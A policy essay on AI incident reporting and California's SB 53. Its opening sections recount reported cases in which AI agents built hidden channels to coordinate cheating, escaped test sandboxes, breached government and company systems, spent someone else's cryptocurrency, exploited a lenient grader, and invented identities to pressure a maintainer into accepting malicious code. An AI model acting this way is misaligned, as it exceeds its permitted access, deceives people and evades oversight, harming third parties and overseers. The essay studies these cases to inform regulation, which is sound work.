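### OpenAI's published cases

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had precursors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test in May and June, set up a hidden message board where they exchanged ideas for cheating. They eventually broke out of the test system and reached the internet. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice, and then cleaned up the affected system. The agents broke out again two days later, and nobody noticed until after the attack on Hugging Face.

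These earlier escapes were useful warnings because they shared causes with the attack. In each case, agents kept looking for a way around an obstacle, and OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough to stop them. Yet SB 53 would probably not have required a report in June, since nobody had died or been injured. The hidden message board might have counted as deception, but OpenAI would have had to report it only if it also concluded that the board showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

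Other OpenAI agents had been using a German-language coding site called DseWiki as a message board since mid-May, and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in September, and that some employees said they had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar cases is reasonable when choosing examples for researchers, but measuring how often something happens requires counting every repetition.

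OpenAI then adopted a voluntary policy, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports on 16 September. By mid-October the number had reached 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most of the cases occurred in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

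OpenAI rated two of those four as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In the other, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a third case, a model that was short of funds for a test task found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet online, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" and made a payment with it.

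The known harm was small, but an agent that behaved the same way with access to a hospital's or a bank's systems could do much more damage. The hospital case also suggests a cause that several other cases may share. OpenAI had used another AI model to grade the agent's work, and the grader marked some of the improperly obtained answers as correct. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in September that such mistakes teach models to cheat, because training rewards any cheating that the grader misses. If Bengio is right, a more capable model trained with the same grader would cheat more effectively. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all training and testing.

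### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Documents that the government later gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show how slowly the news travelled:

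| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke in and retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach internally, after reviewing "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
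| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it | 97 |

The direct harm was minor. The agent could run commands on the server, read some program files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government also said no personal information had been accessed. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the website's security to a fence that was not particularly high.

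The breach might foreshadow a larger accident, in which an agent gets into a system holding medical records and alters or deletes them while pursuing an ordinary task. Nobody had told the agent in this breach to attack anything, and the flaw it used would have let it do more than copy files. But patients' records may be much better protected, so the breach doesn't show that the same agent could have reached them.

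California's 15-day deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the breach counted as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email to Australia. But the deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. The report would also have gone to California, not to the government whose website the agent had entered.

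According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new Australian regulator will be able to penalise AI companies that don't notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government also said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Prosecution may make companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to avoid looking for past incidents. American aviation addressed this problem by protecting pilots who report honest mistakes, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

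### The UK institute's July test

The best-documented of these incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most they could do.

Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and left instructions that other agents in the exercise found and used.

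AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the affected users. It also published its findings. It found no real-world harm. A maintainer had rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it only in an isolated system.

If the maintainer had approved the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the software. A human attacker came close to this in 2024 with XZ Utils, a compression tool in many versions of the Linux operating system. The attacker spent years gaining the trust of the tool's maintainer, apparently using fake accounts to apply pressure, and then hid a back door in the code. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance after some test versions of Linux had already included it.

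AISI's numbers are more informative than OpenAI's because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even so, a regulator should not read 21% as the chance that Mythos 5 will attack strangers. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The zero for the other models is weak evidence, because a model that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still have about a one in ten chance of having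 no incidents in 44 runs.

### What incident reports can prove

One well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. Before July, a company could have argued that an agent would not invent identities to deceive a stranger unless someone told it to. AISI's case refutes that, however common such behavior turns out to be. An organization can also fix the cause of a failure without knowing how often it occurs, as OpenAI and AISI both did when they restricted internet access.

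Comparing companies or years is much harder, because the number of reports depends on several things at once:

number of reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times in a year, one run in 10,000 goes wrong, and the company notices and reports 10% of those incidents. It publishes ten reports. The next year it halves the rate of incidents but finds and reports 80% of them, so the number of reports quadruples to 40 even though the agent has become safer.

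The 2026 record has examples of each difficulty. After the DseWiki story, independent researchers searched for more traces of OpenAI's agents and found them on a dozen other websites, according to Fortune (2026). These findings do not necessarily mean that the agents had become more active. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 cases from public sources came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others.

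One reported incident can cover many occurrences. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in training that left notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI saw this 27 times, but it appears as only one of the 19 published cases.

Public posts are an even weaker basis for counting incidents. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. The study found 698 apparent cases of scheming or similar behaviour, with a fivefold rise in six months. People share a conversation because something odd happened in it, so the proportion can't be applied to ordinary use. Cases rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, which is some evidence that the rise wasn't only due to greater attention. But people were also starting to use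 more capable agents for longer tasks, and the study doesn't separate the effect of greater use from that of worse behaviour.

The number of uses helps only if those uses gave the model an opportunity to cause the same problem. If all 19 of OpenAI's cases came from the billions of runs it reviewed, the rate would be below one in 100 million. AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. Most of OpenAI's runs may not have involved both an obstacle and an open internet connection, so its overall rate would be a poor estimate of the rate in runs that did.

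Anthropic's incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. The company used Claude to check 9.2 million past transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and it found four serious incidents, or fewer than one per two million transcripts. It already knew about all four. They all came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which a mistake had connected the model to the internet while its instructions said that it was offline. The incident rate should therefore be calculated from the number of runs with that mistake, which may be small.

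A count of zero incidents also depends on what a company monitors. An earlier OpenAI monitoring system produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity, according to AiNews. The system caught every case that employees had reported independently. But agents later escaped from a test, and staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI then promised to monitor all training and testing, which suggests that it had not been monitoring some of this work.

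The nuclear programme's method would be more useful than counting incidents, because it would separate trivial incidents from those that came close to disaster. AI companies could already list what stopped each incident. In AISI's case, a careful maintainer was mainly what stopped it, and the institute acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

It is harder to estimate how likely those protections are to fail. Nuclear analysts can use decades of records to estimate how often a generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable records of how often volunteers approve malicious code from an AI agent, and a more persuasive model may appear within months. An agent can also try again after it fails. If each maintainer has a 5% chance of accepting the code, an agent that approaches 20 projects has a 64% chance of getting it into at least one. The maintainer's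 refusal in July is therefore less reassuring than it would be if an agent could try only once.

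## How can a rule make companies produce the missing evidence?

Companies hold most of the records that a regulator would need to judge how close an AI incident came to disaster. An information-forcing rule requires whoever knows about a risk, or could find out about it most cheaply, to produce or disclose the evidence. This eases the evidence dilemma because lawmakers only have to believe that a product's maker can find out about its risks more cheaply than anyone else can, without assuming that the product is dangerous.

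### Making silence cost more than disclosure

A company with no duty to test its product often has a good reason not to. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that would cost the company $30 million in safeguards and lost sales. Testing then costs $7 million on average, while not testing costs nothing until somebody gets hurt. But if a rule bars the company from selling the product without the test, and the product is worth $40 million in profit, the company will test.

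In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a similar mechanism in contract law, the penalty default. Courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules, and a penalty default is one that at least one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to speak up and negotiate a different term. Their main example is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's crankshaft late. The miller couldn't recover the lost profits because the carrier hadn't known how much depended on the delivery. After that ruling, a customer with unusually large potential losses had to disclose them beforehand or bear them. Boardman (2013) notes in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* that scholars have since argued about which contract rules, if any, work this way.

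*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applies the idea to pollution, with California's Proposition 65 as the main example. The 1986 law requires businesses to give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to a listed chemical that causes cancer or reproductive harm. For chemicals that cause cancer, a business is exempt if it can show that lifetime exposure would cause no more than about one extra case per 100,000 people. Private citizens can sue, and the fine can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

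A company can rarely know exactly who breathes its factory's fumes, so it can't be sure that a newspaper advertisement has warned them all. Under the law, though, if state regulators set a numerical limit for the chemical, a company that stays below it doesn't have to warn anyone. Regulators need data to set the limit, which gives companies a reason to supply data they would normally keep to themselves.

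California set nearly 300 limits this way, faster and more cheaply than under ordinary regulation. The state's airborne emissions of carcinogens fell 85% between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally, and one of the law's authors credits it with much of the state's decline. Other rules and industry habits were also changing, so the difference doesn't isolate the law's effect.

A penalty default can also produce less information than lawmakers wanted. US federal agencies must write a long environmental report before they do anything that would significantly affect the environment. Karkkainen describes how they often avoid the report by changing a project until they can declare its effects insignificant. The changes may protect a river or a forest, but the agency chooses them without the full study. An AI developer might likewise keep its training compute just below a reporting threshold.

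The EU's AI Act contains a mild penalty default, because a developer that wants an exception from the Act's compute threshold has to supply the evidence.

### The circle in American chemical law

When the EPA began reviewing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 were already in commerce. Stephenson (2006), in *Chemical Regulation*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains why the agency learned so little about them. Before it could order tests, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find one of two things:

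- The chemical might pose an unreasonable risk.
- Companies made a lot of it, and people or the environment might be substantially exposed.

The first option was circular, because the EPA needed evidence of a risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. The second avoided this problem, but the EPA might have to issue one rule to get companies' exposure data and another to order the tests. A testing rule could take two to ten years.

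GAO found that about 15 years after Congress passed the law, the EPA had received test results on only 22 chemicals. By 2006 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 and had restricted just five chemicals or groups of chemicals. A voluntary programme covered about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts, but its requests were limited to basic data, and companies declined to provide the data for more than 200 of the chemicals.

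The law gave companies a reason not to test new chemicals. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before manufacture and hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to produce any, and most companies didn't. The agency instead estimated a new chemical's dangers based on chemicals with similar structures. Its reviews still led to some action on more than 3,600 new chemicals.

In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to require companies to produce test data. The agency can now issue an order instead of a slow rule, and needing the data to evaluate a chemical's risk is reason enough, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*. The EPA first used this power in 2020, on a pigment called Violet 29. The new data and information volunteered by the only US manufacturer led the agency to revise its draft evaluation, according to JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*.

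But the reform has not led to a surge of testing. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* had 15 entries in spring 2026, or fewer than two a year, compared with roughly seven a year under the old rules. The list leaves out data that companies supplied in other ways, but it still falls well short of the agency's plans. The EPA was expected to start ten orders a year for PFAS alone, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and the list contains five in total. In National Law Review's *EPA Issues Fifth Test Order for a PFAS*, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell expressed surprise at the fifth order, because a European agency had already published a summary of extensive data on the chemical.

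Companies can also fight an order in court. In 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to study how a solvent affects reproduction in birds (E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*). More than two years later, the D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled for the companies because the agency had relied on parts of its record that were not public. The judges didn't question the EPA's power to order tests, but an agency that must justify every request can lose years this way, even when it needs no proof of harm. A draft bill that a House committee discussed in January 2026 would require specific findings for each testing order or rule, which would add to that burden (Hill Heat, 2026).

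### REACH and the cost of checking

The EU made data a condition of sale. Under its REACH regulation, in force since June 2007, companies must register any chemical they put on the EU market in amounts above one metric ton a year (Environmental Defense Fund's *Across the Pond*). The company supplies data on the chemical's properties and its effects on health and the environment, and regulators can demand more (GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, 2007). For the most worrying chemicals, the company generally must also show that it can control the risks before anyone may use them.

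| | US law of 1976 | US law since 2016 | EU's REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The agency | The agency | The company |
| What triggers the duty | A finding of possible risk or high exposure, in a formal rule | The same findings, or a need for data in a risk evaluation, in an order | Making or importing more than one metric ton a year |
| Result | Tests required for fewer than 200 chemicals by 2006 | Orders covering 15 chemicals by spring 2026 | 21,551 chemicals registered by mid-2018 |

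These totals don't measure the same thing, because a registration may contain old studies or estimates based on similar chemicals, while an American test order usually requires new experiments. The European Chemicals Agency also found important information missing from most of the registrations it selected for checking. The EU later raised the minimum share that the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

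REACH therefore got companies to submit something but left regulators with a great deal to verify. An AI regulator that made a test report a condition of release would also have to verify what it received, since a developer could submit a weak test on time.

### Access to platform data

Social media regulators got this kind of remedy late, in 2022, when EU lawmakers adopted Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The article gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, their security arrangements and whether they are studying a serious risk in the EU. The platform can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

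The second route opened only in October 2025, about 15 years after depression among American teenagers began rising steeply. The first visible results were disputes about access. That month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers.

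Article 40 could still improve the research considerably, because researchers could use platform logs instead of teenagers' poor estimates of their own screen time. But a right of access mostly covers evidence that already exists. It would let a researcher ask for the results of an experiment like Meta's Project Mercury, but it wouldn't require a company to run one or finish one it had stopped.

### Fifteen goals for AI

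Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the fullest case for applying this approach to AI. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would supply the missing evidence.

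They propose 15 goals, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks |
| Basic facts about developers and models | Registration of frontier models; documents on intended behaviour, computing resources, security and shutdown procedures |
| Evidence of risk | Internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release and incident reports |
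| Ways for others to use the evidence | Public versions of the documents, courts that compare developers' documents, protection for whistleblowers and labels on AI-generated content |

By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of the goals, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each met one, the goal of having a government institute. California's SB 53 and similar state laws have since narrowed the gap for the United States. None of the seven jurisdictions they assessed had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

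The distinction between process rules and substantive rules is less clear than the paper suggests. Registering a model costs little, and Casper and colleagues are right that a few unnecessary filings do almost no damage. But an independent assessment that takes two months can delay a release if the developer has to finish it first. REACH is also a process rule by their definition, yet it keeps a product off the market if the paperwork is missing.

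Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the California report, and 16 co-authors. The article argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and proposed milestones such as a classification of risks and research on how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Casper and colleagues find these milestones too vague to act on and warn that industry could use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. They also point out that the article did not disclose five authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

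The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, and it reserved its high standard for policies that would be hard to reverse. It didn't specify how regulators should bring these about, whereas Casper and colleagues want governments to require developers to supply the evidence. The record of American chemical law supports requiring this, although the voluntary programme there collected basic data on many more chemicals than the EPA's testing rules did.

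A government can also get evidence by protecting outsiders who look for it. Researchers who test whether a model will help with a crime often have to jailbreak it, which can violate the developer's terms of service and lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. A safe harbour would require little of developers, but it would only help with models that outsiders can already use.

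### Cost, secrecy and free speech

Small companies may struggle to pay for tests and paperwork. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list, but that doesn't help a start-up. Environmental law has more useful answers. Proposition 65 exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees, and REACH requires less data on chemicals sold in small amounts and has companies that sell the same chemical share test results. Thousands of companies registered under REACH, although American chemical companies called it "impractical" when it began, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). An exemption for small AI developers is harder to justify, because a small company can train a dangerous model, while a few kilograms of an ordinary chemical can do only limited harm.

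Companies also have real secrets, such as how they train a model, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help criminals. Casper and colleagues would give regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version. But it is hard to decide what a company may redact. American companies claimed that some information was confidential in about 95% of the notices they filed for new chemicals, and the EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of the claims. Stephenson reports that state officials planning for chemical emergencies had wanted some of this information. REACH is stricter, since a company generally can't keep secret a chemical's trade name or the advice on using it safely. An AI law could similarly list facts that developers must always publish, such as which tests they ran, and make other secrecy claims expire unless the company renews them.

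In the United States, a duty to report may also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most lenient when the government requires facts that nobody seriously disputes. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked Proposition 65 warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists and regulators disagreed about whether it causes cancer. In 2024 the same court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. The judges objected that businesses would have to give opinions on a contested subject, even though the assessments would have gone to the state rather than the public.

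These rulings suggest that an AI law is legally safer if it requires a developer to report which tests it ran and what happened than if it requires a prediction of harm. But a regulator may most want to know the developer's honest judgement of the danger.

### Unread reports and deliberate ignorance

Manufacturers took lead out of taps, ceramics and the foil on wine bottles to avoid printing a Proposition 65 warning, even though few people study the warnings and Karkkainen doubts that signs on a factory fence tell neighbours much. A disclosure rule can work without a large audience if the company expects somebody important to read the report. Casper and colleagues therefore want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with its competitors'. A developer that skipped a test everyone else ran would have to explain why to a judge. But a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been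 hurt, so the rule would still need a regulator with enough staff to read the reports before then.

More seriously, a duty to disclose known dangers can make a company less willing to look for them. In the earlier example, even a $100 million fine for hiding a danger would not affect a company that had never run the $1 million test. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may show the document to a jury.

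Regulators can require companies to test for dangers as well as disclose what they find. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, does this. The American rules for new chemicals required companies only to disclose the evidence they already had, and regulators received few test results. For AI models, a law could specify which dangers a developer must test for.

Tests won't cover everything an AI agent does in ordinary use, so developers would also have to search their logs. A reporting deadline like California's, which starts only when developers discover something to report, gives them no reason to search quickly. A rule could require searches at fixed intervals, reduce the penalty for developers that promptly report what they find, and fine those that don't search.

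## What have AI disclosure laws produced so far?

California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to disclose evidence of risk, has been in effect for nearly a year, since 1 January 2026. Companies have published safety plans that they must follow, and outsiders have begun comparing the companies' conduct with those plans. But most of what the public knows about AI accidents in 2026 came from victims, journalists, voluntary reports and a state investigation.

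### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after losing a fight over a stronger bill, SB 1047. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year. Much of the AI industry opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

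Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Faced with this evidence dilemma, he asked a group of experts for the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Bommasani and colleagues delivered the final version in June 2025 and based it on the principle of "trust but verify". Under this principle, the state trusts companies to design their own tests and safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies and independent experts then check the companies' claims, because a company can disclose a great deal and still mislead people. The report cites the tobacco industry as an example and warns that "transparency alone is insufficient".

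In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a narrower bill, to follow these recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to SB 1047. Its main duties for large developers, apart from incident reporting, are these:

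| Subject | What the company must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow the plan and review it every year | The public, with redactions |
| Each new model | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators took part | The public, with redactions |
| Internal use of models | Send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
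| Whistleblowers | Refrain from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and give them an anonymous internal channel | The state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company |

A company normally sends the internal-use summaries every three months, but it can set another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen says companies may also redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

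Lawmakers also weakened the bill shortly before they passed it. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the internal-use assessments confidential, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these protections as too narrow. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

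### Outside checks in Europe, New York and Illinois

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that it used none.

The EU's code of practice is stricter on this point. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this step if a model is no riskier than a similar one that has already passed the process, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, since even METR lacks the capacity to test every important model.

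Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the European Commission but have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so. It can therefore see more than California's regulator, but outside researchers can't find mistakes in documents that only the Commission has. The Californian law gives the public more to read, though the state's officials can't easily tell what a company has left out.

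New York's legislature at first passed a stronger bill than California's SB 53. According to LawAI, a research institute, the bill would mainly have required large developers to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. It would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Lawmakers later replaced most of this with California's approach. The amended law and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, so neither has produced any evidence yet.

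*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports signs of a consensus on making companies publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement on who should check them. California leaves it to the company to judge whether its framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would license independent organisations to make that judgement for very large developers (King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*).

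The bill would also override the three state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, for instance on free-speech grounds, the ban on similar state duties would remain. The country could then have less disclosure than it has now. Adding one sentence to the bill to link the ban to the federal duties would fix this.

### What the companies published

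Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate framework to meet the law. Anthropic posted its document on an online portal that made it hard to download the file or copy the text, which is a small obstacle for anyone comparing the companies' promises.

Anthropic's framework still includes cyber risks, which the company's main policy no longer covers, because the law counts some AI-driven cyberattacks as catastrophic risks. A company can lower its ambitions on a risk the law covers, but it can't remove that risk from its published plans.

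The reports on individual models have probably added less. ZwillGen notes that a company can meet the reporting duty with a system card or model card, which leading developers already published with most releases. The law mainly makes publication more reliable. In 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card. A large developer that did this with a new frontier model today could face a penalty.

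Published promises also let outsiders accuse a company of breaking the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group thinks this may have violated SB 53. This is a watchdog's accusation, not a finding, but under a purely voluntary policy the group could have complained only about a broken promise.

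### What the state had to find out for itself

SB 53 was much less useful when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Pho recounts that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report, although Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

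OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to publish embarrassing incidents, since it already publishes its own.

The confidential filings might have given the state some warning. When companies assess their internal use of models, they have to address the risk that a model will get around internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That is close to what happened in OpenAI's tests. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries raised the problem, or whether anyone at the Office of Emergency Services read them in time.

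California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used ordinary investigative powers instead. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as part of what his office described as an investigation into the attack, and sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

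That difference may exaggerate how much OpenAI withheld, because one public report can cover many occurrences. But the 80 may also be an undercount, because OpenAI can only admit to incidents it has found. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's demand for "far more". No court has ruled on these allegations.

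The complaint's title page cites California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, both much older than SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations if it decided that OpenAI had misled many customers, and an order to change the company's testing could cost it more than any fine.

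### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

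The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

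OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Both could be partly true. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and a company that gives outsiders access to its systems needs to control what information leaves the company.

SB 53 may offer little help even if Korbak is right. It protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address it. METR is a private nonprofit, so the law doesn't expressly protect employees who talk to it.

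This matters for the evidence as well as for the three researchers. METR's detailed August report is one of the main public sources on the attack, and METR could investigate because OpenAI invited it and had employees talk to it. If employees now hesitate to answer evaluators, later reports may contain less, and readers could not tell what was missing. A company can cause this unintentionally, because people who see colleagues lose their jobs in an unexplained dispute about sensitive information will probably become more cautious.

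A legal right of access would make an auditor much less dependent on the company's goodwill. The auditor could ask for particular records and tell the regulator if the company refused, and a separate rule could protect employees who answered honestly. The auditor would still depend on the company's logs.

### Judgements on the first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, predicted much of this soon after SB 53 passed. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It therefore expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company is such a case.

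ARI also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI goes too far when it adds that the law does not require companies to reduce a known risk "in any way", because a company that promises a safeguard has to provide it.

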